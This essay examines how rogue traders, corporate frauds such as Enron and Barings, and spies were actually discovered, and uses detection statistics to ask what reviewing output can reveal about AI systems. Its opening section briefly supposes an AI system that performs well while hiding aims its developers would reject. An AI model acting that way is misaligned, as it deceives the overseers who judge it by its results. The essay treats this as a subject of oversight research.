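# How the misconduct of trusted high performers was discovered in trading, fraud and espionage, and what this implies for reviewing the output of AI systems

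## What counts as discovery

Banks, companies and intelligence services have all suffered serious harm from people they rated highly. A trusted high performer is someone whose results please their superiors and who gains freedom of action as a result, such as a larger trading limit or access to more secrets. An organisation that knows what exposed the last offender has some idea where to look for the next.

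The misconduct differs by field. A rogue trader takes positions that the bank has not authorised, or hides losses, usually behind false entries in the bank's books. Nick Leeson had been reporting large profits from Singapore before his losses brought down the British bank Barings in 1995. Corporate fraud means deceiving investors or creditors about a company's finances, or taking the company's money, and the admired performer may be one executive or the whole firm. In insider espionage, someone cleared to see a government's secrets passes them to another state. Ana Montes, a highly regarded analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba until 2001.

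The question now applies to AI systems, which their developers and users judge mostly by what they produce, such as answers, code or completed tasks. A system can do well by that measure while pursuing aims that its developers did not intend and would reject, which is roughly what researchers mean by misalignment. Cases of human misconduct may help show whether reviewing output would reveal such aims, because organisations have judged people by their output for much longer and investigators have reconstructed some of the failures in detail.

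### Trigger, proof and announcement

"Discovery" can refer to several moments, which may be months apart. The trigger is the event or person that starts the chain leading to exposure. Proof comes later, when somebody establishes what happened in enough detail to convince a board, a regulator or a court. The public announcement, when outsiders learn that something is wrong, may come before or after the proof.

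Enron, a Houston energy company that was once the seventh largest company in the United States, illustrates the difference well because many people have argued over who exposed it. In The Justice's *Watkins reflects on her role in Enron collapse* (2011), former Enron vice president Sherron Watkins recalls a "phenomenal performance", with the share price doubling every three years until late 2001.

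Enron made the announcement in a quarterly earnings release on 16 October 2001. Bala Dharan, a professor of accounting at Rice University, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002 that Enron had claimed a "pro forma" profit (one that leaves out items of the company's choosing) in the release while it was losing money, and had labelled about $1 billion of bad news as non-recurring. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. An internal report that came out on 1 February 2002 gave the first thorough proof. It documented dozens of transactions with special purpose entities, which are separate companies that a firm sets up for a narrow purpose. Enron used them to keep debts and poor investments out of its own accounts.

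The trigger is harder to date, because the answer depends on the rule one adopts for finding it.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, had to decide who brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The frauds remain alleged because nearly all the lawsuits ended in settlements without any admission of wrongdoing. The economists read about 800 news articles per case and looked for "the initial force that starts the landslide", because the person the press calls the whistleblower sometimes only speeds up a scandal that is already coming out. They credited a newspaper only if it dug up the story itself, and not if the article attributed its information to a source, even an anonymous one.

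Any such rule leaves room for judgement, so a law student and at least one of the three economists coded each case separately, and all three economists discussed the doubtful ones. A year later they split the cases between them and coded everything again without looking at the earlier answers. They also found that the stock lost 20 per cent on average in the two days around the date they had picked. This is decent evidence that the dates are right in general, though it doesn't confirm the date in any one case.

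Surveys of more ordinary workplace fraud use the same convention. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), for example, has a section on "initial detection".

### Who exposed Enron

By the initial-force rule, a newspaper article exposed Enron. The company's case summary in the *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) begins with a story by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. According to the Dallas Observer's *The Claim Game*, the story ran in September 2000 in this weekly regional insert, which had a circulation of about 100,000, and the Journal never printed it in its national edition.

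Weil's article was about an accounting method that let Enron and other energy traders book the estimated lifetime profit of a long-term contract immediately, so that reported earnings consisted largely of forecasts that nobody outside could check. James Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), testified to Congress that his involvement with Enron began in October 2000, when a friend asked whether he had seen Weil's article. Short sellers then looked harder at the company and its financing entities. Fortune and the New York Times published sceptical pieces a few months later, the chief executive Jeffrey Skilling resigned in August 2001, and the misstatements came out not long after.

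Watkins comes late in this sequence. The press began calling her a whistleblower in early 2002, for instance in Pellegrini's profile for Time magazine, *Person of the Week Enron Whistleblower Sherron Watkins*. That February, she testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives that she had sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, on 14 August 2001, the day she heard of Skilling's resignation, and had met Lay on 22 August. Her memos became public only when a congressional committee released them on 14 January 2002, six weeks after Enron went bankrupt. One congressman at the hearing told her that she was not a whistleblower in the traditional sense, since she had raised the matter inside the company and still worked there.

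Other rules would credit other people. If the credit goes to the insider who warned the chairman in writing, Watkins is the obvious candidate, although she testified that colleagues had voiced worries before her. If it goes to whoever revealed the problem that sank the company, Weil is ruled out, since he told the Dallas Observer that he had not written about the issue that sent Enron into its "death spiral". Two other Journal reporters, Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller, pursued the partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Reporters Follow the Enron Money in High-Stakes Whodunit*, they mentioned these partnerships in a column in late August 2001, which prompted an inside source to phone them and supply documents. Under this second rule, Enron counts as a case discovered through a tip to journalists.

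One can also trace a discovery further back. Weil looked into Enron because an acquaintance in the investment business phoned him in July 2000 and suggested he find out where its earnings came from. Dyck and colleagues admit that they can't rule out hidden tips from employees, which would make their count of employees too low. The Enron call seems a weaker objection, since the caller was an outsider who suggested a question and left Weil to answer it from public documents. But if a call like that counts as the initial force, many discoveries now credited to journalists would have to be credited to someone else.

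The rule sensibly excludes mere doubt. John Olson, an analyst at a small Houston investment firm, was right to doubt Enron before almost anyone else did, but nothing came of his doubts. *Man Who Doubted Enron Enjoys New Recognition* (Schwartz, 2002) reports that in June 2001 Lay sent Olson's boss a note saying that Olson had been wrong about Enron for over ten years.

The initial-force rule is probably the best one for comparing cases, because it is based on what caused the exposure, not on who became famous for it. But it requires a causal account of each case, and the one for Enron has a weak point. Weil's article is linked to the collapse through the short sellers, and nobody can show that Smith and Emshwiller would have missed the partnerships without him. Weil himself thought that "all sorts of people were 'first'". The label also depends on a threshold. Dyck and colleagues reassign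 a case to short sellers when bets against the stock in the three months before the revelation are more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level. This test moved the technology company 3Com from "newspaper" to "short seller" but did not change Enron's label.

### What "oversight" can mean

A claim that oversight missed or caught a fraud is similarly ambiguous, because "oversight" can refer to three activities. Performance review judges a person or system by the quality of results, such as profits, appraisals or finished work. A record check compares what someone reports with records that person does not control, such as those of a bank or a counterparty (the other side of a trade). An investigation that follows a suspicion can prove the misconduct but cannot be what first reveals it, unless it uncovers a quite different offence from the one suspected.

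Enron's accounts for 2000 show why performance reviews have trouble detecting this kind of fraud. The company owned stakes in young technology and power firms, and to protect itself against a fall in their value, it made contracts with a group of entities called the Raptors. Watkins understood these to belong to a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. When the stakes fell, Enron recorded about $500 million of losses on its investments and about $500 million of revenue from these entities, so the losses had no net effect on reported income. But the Raptors had essentially no other business, and they relied on Enron's own stock to pay what they owed. When that stock fell too, they could not pay. By August 2001 they owed Enron more than $700 million. Watkins urged Lay to find out who had lost that money, because she thought the company had a very large problem if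 the loss was going to fall on Enron's shareholders.

The fraud therefore kept a $500 million loss out of Enron's reported income for 2000, the figure a reviewer would look at. Watkins testified that the arrangement was common knowledge inside the firm and that most colleagues assumed some accounting rule allowed it. When she took her concerns to one of Enron's lawyers, he answered that Arthur Andersen, the auditor, and Vinson & Elkins, the outside law firm, would not risk their firms by giving wrong advice.

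Lay ordered an investigation after Watkins's warning, but it achieved little. Enron gave the job to Vinson & Elkins, which had approved many of the deals, although Watkins had asked it not to. The terms ruled out second-guessing the accounting or analysing the transactions in detail, and the company decided against hiring an independent accountant. The law firm reported on 15 October 2001 that the problem was essentially one of appearances. The next day Enron announced its losses. According to Whistleblower Network News, the Journal's investigative articles and a preliminary inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, followed. Watkins recalls, in an account from the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler, that the board began its formal investigation only after the Journal's articles had appeared.

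### Reconciliation

The most common record check is reconciliation, in which someone matches two sets of accounts line by line. Suppose a trader has made the following entries, and the counterparty sends its own statement of the same trades.

| Trade | Trader's entry in the bank's books | Counterparty's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bought 100 contracts at $50 | Sold 100 contracts at $50 |
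| 2 | Sold 40 contracts at $52 | Bought 40 contracts at $52 |
| 3 | Sold 60 contracts at $55 | No entry |

The third trade never happened. Suppose the price has since dropped to $45. According to the books, the trader has sold everything and made $380 ($80 on the second trade and $300 on the third). According to the statement, the bank still holds 60 contracts bought at $50 each. It has lost $300 on those and made $80 on the ones it sold, so it is down $220 and will lose more if the price keeps falling. A manager who looks only at the results in the books sees a good trader, but a clerk who compares the two columns can see that the third trade is missing from the statement without having to judge the trader's skill.

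A missing line proves little on its own. Statements arrive late and people mistype things, so a trader can often explain it away. The check exposes the trader only if someone who does not answer to the trader follows it up.

Who performs a check also matters, because an existing check can start to work when different people carry it out. At Footstar, a US shoe retailer in Dyck and colleagues' sample, a service centre inside the company prepared the monthly reconciliations of supplier accounts against the main ledger. In October 2002 management gave this work to the corporate accounting group in New York, which found significant discrepancies in how the centre had been doing it. Footstar eventually cut its reported earnings by $55 million over five and a half years.

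An audit may be a weaker check than a record check. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as attesting to financial statements on the basis of information that the company provides. To the extent that this is so, the auditor is checking the company's statements against information from the same company.

Reconciliation can also miss a scheme when both sides' records agree, as Enron illustrates. On Watkins's account, nobody disputed what the Raptors owed, so their books and Enron's would presumably have matched on every line. She recognized the scheme by asking who had actually lost the $700 million.

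The claim that routine performance review seldom exposes trusted offenders raises two questions. The first is how often performance review triggered the discovery. Published figures answer this only indirectly, because they mostly sort cases by who came forward. Dyck and colleagues credit auditors with about a tenth of the frauds exposed by someone other than the firm itself, but they file Footstar's reconciliation under "firm" and "employee", so a successful record check can look like a tip. The second question is whether the results contained anything at the time that a careful reviewer might have recognised as a sign of misconduct.

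## How often each route comes first, and how much is never found

None of the main counts of how misconduct is discovered reports trusted high performers separately, but they can still give rough limits on how often each route comes first.

For workplace fraud, the largest count comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys examiners every two years. For fraud at large US companies, there are the 216 cases that Dyck and colleagues sorted by the initial-force rule. For espionage, *Be Aware*, US security guidance republished by Military.com, gives percentages for arrested spies who had held a security clearance (official permission to see secrets). Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, assembled a database of Americans charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it.

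| Source | Cases and design | What came first | Time to discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association of Certified Fraud Examiners | 2,402 workplace frauds in 143 countries and territories; each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 | Tips 43%, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, nine smaller categories 29% | Median of 12 months |
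| Dyck and colleagues | 216 alleged frauds, 1996 to 2004, at US companies with at least $750 million in assets; the economists traced each one through press coverage | Inside the firm: 64 cases. Outside management and the board: 152 cases, of which employees 26 (17%), short sellers 22 (14%), analysts 21 (14%), media 20 (13%), industry regulators 20 (13%), auditors 16 (10.5%), SEC 10 (7%), others 17 (11%) | Median of 1.2 years for the 152 cases and 1.3 years for the 64, with a cap of three years on any one case |
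| *Be Aware* | Arrested American spies who had held a clearance; no number of cases | A source in the foreign service in about half | 47% in the first year of spying |
| Taylor and Snow | 139 Americans charged with spying, from public information, with cases up to 1996 | No count by route | At the first attempt: 23% up to 1977, 38% from 1978 |

The four samples differ so much that comparing percentages between rows would be misleading. Each needs some explanation before its figures mean much.

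### Workplace fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey covers people who defraud the organisation they work for. Examiners could submit a case only if the investigation was over and they were reasonably sure who had done it. The association received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. Ninety per cent of the frauds involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6 per cent involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, so few of the cases probably resembled Barings or Enron.

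| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months until then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
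| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| Other | 5% | – |

Tips have been the most common route in every edition since the first in 1996. But the seven kinds of routine check in the table, from internal audit to surveillance, together came first in 45 per cent of cases, slightly more than tips. So routine oversight often comes first, at least for ordinary workplace fraud, if "oversight" means every kind of check.

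The narrower claim about performance review is better supported. A judgement of someone's results would naturally be counted only under management review, so performance review accounts for at most roughly 13 per cent of cases. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because management review also includes checking records such as invoices and bank statements.

The shares also depend on who answered. Twenty-two per cent of the respondents were internal auditors and 59 per cent worked in-house for a single organisation, so frauds that surfaced through a company's own checks had a good chance of getting into the sample. Frauds that a manager noticed and settled by quietly dismissing the employee may never have reached an examiner. The sample also leans towards big cases, because each respondent could submit only their largest, and about 29 per cent had investigated more than 20 frauds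 in the previous two years.

The months in the last column cover only the frauds that each method found, so they don't measure how much it missed. Reconciliation exposed its frauds after a median of 8 months, against 12 for tips, and the association concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. (The factor of four compares 6 months for surveillance with 24 for law enforcement.) Reconciliation can expose a mismatch the next time someone compares the records, but a scheme that keeps both sets in agreement continues until something else exposes it. Its long duration then counts against that other method, so reconciliation could miss nearly every fraud and still have a median of 8 months. Examiners reported that the offender had forced or altered a reconciliation in 7 per cent of cases.

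The association also publishes median losses by detection method, but for a different set of cases. The table of losses covers 1,044 frauds, fewer than half of the total, and tips account for a third of them, compared with 43 per cent overall. For cases that began with law enforcement, the median loss is $890,000 in a chart and $500,000 in the table. Multiplying each method's share of cases by its median loss, to find out which method exposes the most money, would therefore mix two samples.

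Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 14 for managers and 23 for owners or executives. This fits the idea that people with more authority are harder to expose. But rank is only a rough stand-in for trust, and senior people commit different frauds from junior ones. False financial statements, for instance, took a median of 24 months to come to light.

### Fraud at large US companies

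Dyck and colleagues built the corporate sample from lawsuits. When a share price falls sharply, specialist law firms look for grounds to sue on behalf of all the shareholders, so they reasoned that a serious fraud at a big listed company would almost always lead to such a suit. Of 2,171 suits, 501 were against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The hard part was removing the frivolous ones. They dropped suits that a judge had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned the conduct of outsiders such as underwriters, which left 230. They then removed 14 in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements, leaving 216.

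Some of the remaining cases would not strike most people as fraud. In one alleged fraud, the pharmacy chain CVS described its expansion plans positively without disclosing that a national shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale them back.

The resulting percentages cover only the 152 frauds that someone other than management or the board exposed, though people often quote them as if they covered all 216. Of all 216, employees exposed 12 per cent rather than 17, auditors 7 rather than about 10, and the SEC under 5 rather than 7. Management or the board revealed the other 64, or 30 per cent. Before the economists reassigned some cases to short sellers, they had credited management or the board with 74, or 34 per cent.

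Internal controls seldom seem to have started the 64 cases discovered inside the firm. The great majority followed a change of managers or a financial or economic crisis that forced a major restructuring. New managers have little reason to protect their predecessors' numbers, and a company short of money has to work out what it really owns. Most of these cases therefore provide little evidence that routine oversight works.

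The figure for short sellers is the least reliable in the table. They are credited with 5 cases on the basis of press coverage alone. The other 17 come from the test for unusual betting against the stock, and ten of those had previously counted as exposures from inside the firm. The remaining categories look more reliable. The distribution hardly changed when the economists kept only the 112 cases with the clearest evidence of who came first. The main effect of weighting each case by the size of its fines and settlements was to raise the media's share from 13 to 24 per cent.

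These shares also change with the rules and with public attention. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the law on auditing and company accounts, and auditors got new professional standards at about the same time. Among frauds exposed from outside, the share found by auditors rose from 6 per cent before these changes to 24 per cent after them. The SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and employees' share fell from 18 to 13. Dyck and colleagues can't separate the effects of the different reforms, and the period after them is short. But the auditors' share rose so much that the earlier 6 per cent probably depended as much on how hard they were looking as on what they were able to find.

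The firm's own share of discoveries also depends on which companies are sampled. The economists put it at about a third, but it was higher in the two other samples they used for comparison. The firm itself was the source in 49 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the years, among companies that restated their accounts, and in 71 per cent among companies that the SEC had sanctioned. The economists explain that bigger companies attract more scrutiny from outside, and the companies in those two samples were typically much smaller. The large role of journalists, analysts and short sellers is therefore a finding about very big listed companies, and it might not hold for a trading desk, whose positions outsiders rarely see.

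### Espionage

*Be Aware* lists four main ways in which spies come to light: US sources within the foreign intelligence service, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from a friend or spouse, and the spies' own mistakes. In about half of the cases, the information came from a defector, or from a US agent or friend inside the foreign service. Over "the past 20 years", the authorities arrested 26 per cent of the spies before they could do any damage and caught 47 per cent during their first year.

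It is unclear whether the 47 per cent includes the 26 per cent. If it does, just over half of the spies lasted longer than a year; otherwise, only about a quarter did. It probably does, since somebody the FBI arrests before any damage is done has presumably not been spying for a year.

The guidance gives no references or number of cases, but the same passage appears under the title *Treason 101* on an archived US government website. The site also carries *Espionage by the Numbers*, by Lynn Fischer of the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency. It describes an unclassified database that the agency's research centre kept of Americans convicted of espionage since the Second World War, with over 100 variables for 148 cases up to 1998. A third article on the site, *The Insider Espionage Threat*, is by Heuer, who worked at the same research centre. It defines its group in almost the same words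 as the guidance, as people with a clearance arrested "during the past 20 years". According to the article, about 75 per cent of them had volunteered to a foreign service or joined through a close friend who had.

Fischer's database is therefore the likely source, and "the past 20 years" probably means roughly 1978 to 1998. This is an inference from shared wording and a shared website. Without a list of cases, nobody can check the figure of one half by recounting them.

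Taylor and Snow did not count cases by exposure route, so their study can't be used to check how often each route comes first. Their published list of spies gives motives, dates, length of espionage, military service and occupation. They do compare how quickly spies were caught. Excluding those who defected and escaped arrest, 23 per cent of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent of those detected from 1978 on. Being caught on a first attempt is a stricter test than being caught within a first year, so the 38 per cent fits reasonably well with the guidance's 47 per cent for the first year.

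The agreement between the counts is weaker support than it looks because they draw on the same cases. Taylor and Snow acknowledge that research on American spies would be impossible without the work of two Defense Department bodies. One is the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps its own database of cases going back to 1947, compiled from open sources.

They credit the rise from 23 to 38 per cent partly to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve wiretaps in national security cases without publicity. The court issued an average of 530 orders a year between 1980 and 1994, whereas attorneys general had approved about 177 warrantless surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974. Before the act, judges often rejected wiretap evidence, and the FBI became reluctant to use it. Some spies whom the FBI caught early in those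 years may therefore never have been charged, and would be missing from the database. Part of the rise could come from more prosecutions of early cases, even if the FBI found them no faster.

### Beginners and long-running spies

The averages for espionage combine two very different kinds of spy. From 1976 on, at least 16 people in Taylor and Snow's database telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to sell secrets. In each case the FBI found out, sent someone to meet the seller, bought the material and made an arrest. Another would-be spy threw a package of classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the Washington fire department, which took it away. Daniel Richardson, an army tank instructor with a reputation as a mediocre soldier, called the embassy shortly after he was demoted for persistent lateness.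 The FBI intercepted the call, and an agent posing as a Soviet officer met him.

These people were hardly trusted high performers, and reviewing their work played no part in exposing them. Routine monitoring of the place where they had to go to sell anything caught them quickly. That monitoring was aimed at the foreign buyer and did not depend on anyone's opinion of the employee.

Robert Lipka is at the other extreme. He had worked for the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The FBI arrested him in 1996, 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

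Mixing the two groups hides how much catching long-running spies depended on luck with sources. If the guidance's two figures apply to the same 100 arrested spies, sources exposed 50 of them, and 47 lasted less than a year. If sources exposed beginners and long-running spies equally often, they exposed about half of the 53 who lasted longer. If they exposed no beginners, they exposed 50 of those 53. The true number is probably closer to 50, because a source inside a foreign service can usually name only people that service has dealt with, and many beginners never dealt with one because an FBI agent met them first.

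Counting arrests also makes beginners look more important than they are. Suppose ten people start spying every year, and the FBI arrests five of them after three months and the other five after eight years. Each group supplies half the arrests, but on any given day about 40 long-running spies are at work and only one or two beginners. An organisation that wants to know who might be betraying it now should pay more attention to how the long-running spies were discovered.

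Secrecy probably distorts the record in the same direction, leading public databases to credit sources with too few exposures. Governments hide their sources, and Taylor and Snow relied solely on public information. They note that prosecutors did not use the most damaging evidence against the Soviet atomic spy Julius Rosenberg at his trial, because doing so would have compromised sensitive methods.

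### Estimating what nobody found

All these figures leave out misconduct that never came to light. Estimating how much there is requires comparing organisations where nearly all misconduct suddenly came to light with similar ones where detection went on as usual. Enron's collapse made something close to this comparison possible.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, audited roughly a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. It did not survive the scandal, so its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Short sellers and journalists were also looking for the next Enron among Andersen's clients. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treat this as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that resembles a deliberate test.

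The starting point is a rule of probability. Let F stand for a company committing fraud. Then

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught | F).

Nobody can observe the share of companies that commit fraud, but we can estimate it by dividing the share with a known fraud by the detection likelihood, which is the share of frauds that come to light. If 3 companies in 100 have a known fraud and the detection likelihood is one third, then 9 in 100 are committing fraud.

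To estimate how much fraud is never found, the economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody expected Andersen to collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds.

In each group, the share of companies with a revealed fraud equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection likelihood. Dividing the figure for the other companies by the figure for Andersen's clients gives

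revealed (others) / revealed (Andersen) = [Pr(F) × detection] (others) / [Pr(F) × detection] (Andersen).

The first assumption is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, so Pr(F) cancels. The ratio of the two observed rates then equals the detection likelihood at ordinary companies divided by the likelihood at Andersen's former clients. The second assumption is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at those clients. The denominator is then 1, so the ratio is the detection likelihood in normal times.

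The second assumption is surely too strong. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the denominator is less than 1, which makes the ratio larger than the true likelihood of detection. The ratio is therefore an upper bound on the share of fraud that normally comes to light, and it gives a lower bound on how much fraud there is.

Dyck and colleagues report the total number of cases and the ratio for each of their four measures of misconduct, from which we can calculate the counts for the two groups.

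| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities frauds that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements of accounts, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

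Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, give the clearest example of how to estimate what is never found. Misstatements came to light at 14.4 per cent of Andersen's former clients. If they were just as common elsewhere, about 347 of the 2,404 other companies had one too. Only 117 of those misstatements (34 per cent) came to light, so about 230 stayed hidden. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients found only four in five of their misstatements, the true rate would be about 18 per cent. About 434 of the other companies would then have had a misstatement, and the 117 known cases would be only 27 per cent of them.

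The economists pooled the first two measures for their best estimate, because new auditors were most likely to expose problems of that kind. This gave a detection likelihood of 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so total fraud would be about three times what is known, with a range of 2.2 to 4.1 times. Pooling all four measures gave 0.38. Lawsuits reveal a fraud under way at 3.4 per cent of large companies in an average year. If allegations are counted as fraud, the best estimate implies that about 10 per cent of large companies are committing securities fraud at any time.

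### How far to trust the estimate

Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, as the firm's reputation might suggest. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including two scores that predict manipulation from a company's published accounts. The most concerning difference was in restatements, which 16.4 per cent of Andersen's clients had, against 13.7 per cent of the others. That gap may well be chance. If it were real and lasting, the detection likelihood for restatements would be about 0.40 instead of 0.34, which is still inside the confidence interval.

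They also repeated the comparison for frauds revealed between 2004 and 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. A ratio near 1 would mean that Andersen's former clients were no longer unusual. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC releases, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for lawsuits, and none differed significantly from 1. The lawsuit ratio is not very reassuring on its own, though it rests on only 53 cases. The comparison also tested whether new auditors had merely brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway. If they had, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer frauds left to reveal in the later years, and they did not.

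Two facts suggest that the hidden share is even larger than the estimate. Scrutiny increased everywhere after Enron and the 2002 collapse of the telecoms company WorldCom, so more frauds than usual came to light in the "normal" group. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept their old audit partner, who moved to another firm and took the account along, and those clients may have been re-examined less strictly than the rest.

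The more serious doubt is whether the estimate measures the detection of fraud. Of the 189 cases behind the figure of 0.33, 168 are restatements. The economists point out that restatements do not capture fraud, since a company can misstate its accounts without meaning to deceive anyone. An auditor who takes over a suspect client may also insist on correcting judgements that another auditor would have let stand. If so, some of the extra discoveries at Andersen's clients were differences of opinion, and the ratio understates ordinary detection. The measure closest to deliberate deception, frauds that auditors exposed, gives a similar ratio but rests on 7 cases against 14.

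One third is a reasonable working figure for serious misstatement at large listed companies around 2002. Applying it to rogue traders or spies would be guesswork, because neither field has had an event like Andersen's collapse, which suddenly put a large and fairly typical group under suspicion for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

However, the experiment does bear on the claim about routine oversight, because the new auditors were doing a routine job. They found problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden, because they were suspicious of the accounts and had no earlier approval of their own to defend. So the fact that auditors usually make only a small share of discoveries does not prove that the evidence was out of their reach. The frauds that stay hidden may also differ from those that surface. If the undiscovered two thirds are mostly frauds that no employee or journalist would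 ever hear about, the published shares exaggerate how much fraud tips and the press can uncover.

### Misconduct that ends too early to be counted

A second gap in the data, by contrast, makes routine checks look less effective than they are. When a clerk notices a false entry in its first week and the company corrects it, there is no lawsuit or press coverage, and often no fraud examiner. Dyck and colleagues note that their study of who exposed frauds lacks such cases, as well as frauds that controls deterred. They call the share they credit to internal governance "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate" of what it prevents and corrects, so they left the internal cases out of most of their analysis.

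An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 frauds begin, and reconciliation stops 60 of them privately within a month. About a third of the other 40 become public, or 13, and routine checks expose 3 of those. A researcher who works from public cases would credit routine checks with 3 of 13 discoveries, or 23 per cent. Including the 60 private discoveries, the true figure is 63 of 73, or 86 per cent.

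The fraud examiners' survey fills part of this gap, since it includes many cases that stayed private. Organisations did not refer 46 per cent of its cases to law enforcement. Of those organisations, 51 per cent gave as a reason that internal discipline was enough, and 35 per cent said they feared bad publicity. The private cases probably help explain why routine checks do much better in this survey than in the corporate sample, though differences in the size and type of fraud must also explain some of the contrast. Even this survey leaves out cases that nobody thought serious enough to call in an examiner.

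The espionage data have the same gap. Taylor and Snow list only people whom the government charged, so their database omits employees who lost a clearance after odd behaviour, before passing on any information, even if they would have become spies.

The schemes of trusted high performers have by definition survived the early checks, so fraud and espionage cases that lasted for years are the right ones for learning what eventually exposes such people. But these cases are a poor guide to whether the checks are worth having, because they exclude everyone the checks stopped.

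## Market shocks and cash crises

Some schemes survive every check and come to light only because they run out of money. False entries can hide a loss from colleagues, but the other side of the trade still expects to be paid. Invented profits eventually cost money too, because investors or a head office will want to spend them. The offender usually borrows the cash or takes it from other customers, and then owes that money as well. A fund that invents a return of 1 per cent a month doubles what it owes in just under six years if its investors leave their gains in the fund.

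### How Leeson paid for his losses

Barings allowed Leeson to trade futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, using a low-risk strategy the bank called switching. When a contract's price differed between the Osaka and Singapore exchanges, he was supposed to buy on the cheaper one and sell the same amount on the other, so that a fall in the index would cost Barings nothing overall. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the Bank of England's official inquiry, describes how he instead ran large unmatched positions in error account 88888, which he had opened in July 1992.

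Leeson also used account 88888 to invent profits. On 23 January 1995, the account bought 3,000 contracts from the switching account on the exchange floor at 17,810 points. He then had the settlements staff record an average price of 18,815. Each contract was worth 500 yen per point, so the extra 1,005 points gave the switching account a false profit of about 1.5 billion yen (roughly £10 million) and account 88888 an equal loss. The hidden loss therefore grew with each invented profit as well as when the market moved against him.

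Leeson had to cover his losses in cash almost immediately. Futures exchanges value every position daily, and, as The Independent explained after the collapse, traders had 24 hours to meet a margin call, the demand for money to cover a loss. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later court case, Leeson first used surplus money that customers had deposited as security for their own trades. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, so he began asking London for dollars that were not linked to any particular customer.

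| Date | Cumulative hidden loss | Money sent to Singapore that London could not match to clients or positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1993 | £23 million | £22 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million | £120 million |
| Late February 1995 | £827 million | £306 million |

The loss figures come from *Not Just One Man*, and the funding figures come from a confidential report for the bank's administrators, described in Gleeson's *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (1995). The funding grew with the losses, so anyone who had asked what the money was for would have had a good chance of finding account 88888. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that nobody in London independently checked the funding requests (Hansard, 1995). Managers seem to have thought they were lending the money to clients, and did not ask why loans of more than £300 million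 were backed by only about £31 million of client collateral.

### The fall after the Kobe earthquake

The earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, when the Nikkei stood at 19,350. Account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures at that point. Three days later Leeson bought 10,814 contracts, and he kept buying as the market fell. By 22 February he held 55,206 contracts for March and 5,640 for June, a total of 60,846. The loss for each point the index fell was therefore

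60,846 contracts × 500 yen = 30.4 million yen,

or nearly £200,000 at roughly 155 yen to the pound, the rate at the time. A fall of 100 points meant finding about £20 million by the next day.

Kong, in *Collapse of Barings*, gives the index on 23 February as 17,580, which is 1,770 points below its level on the day of the earthquake. Multiplying the two figures gives

1,770 points × 30.4 million yen = 53.8 billion yen,

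or about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's recorded capital at about the same amount, so the sum appears to explain the collapse neatly.

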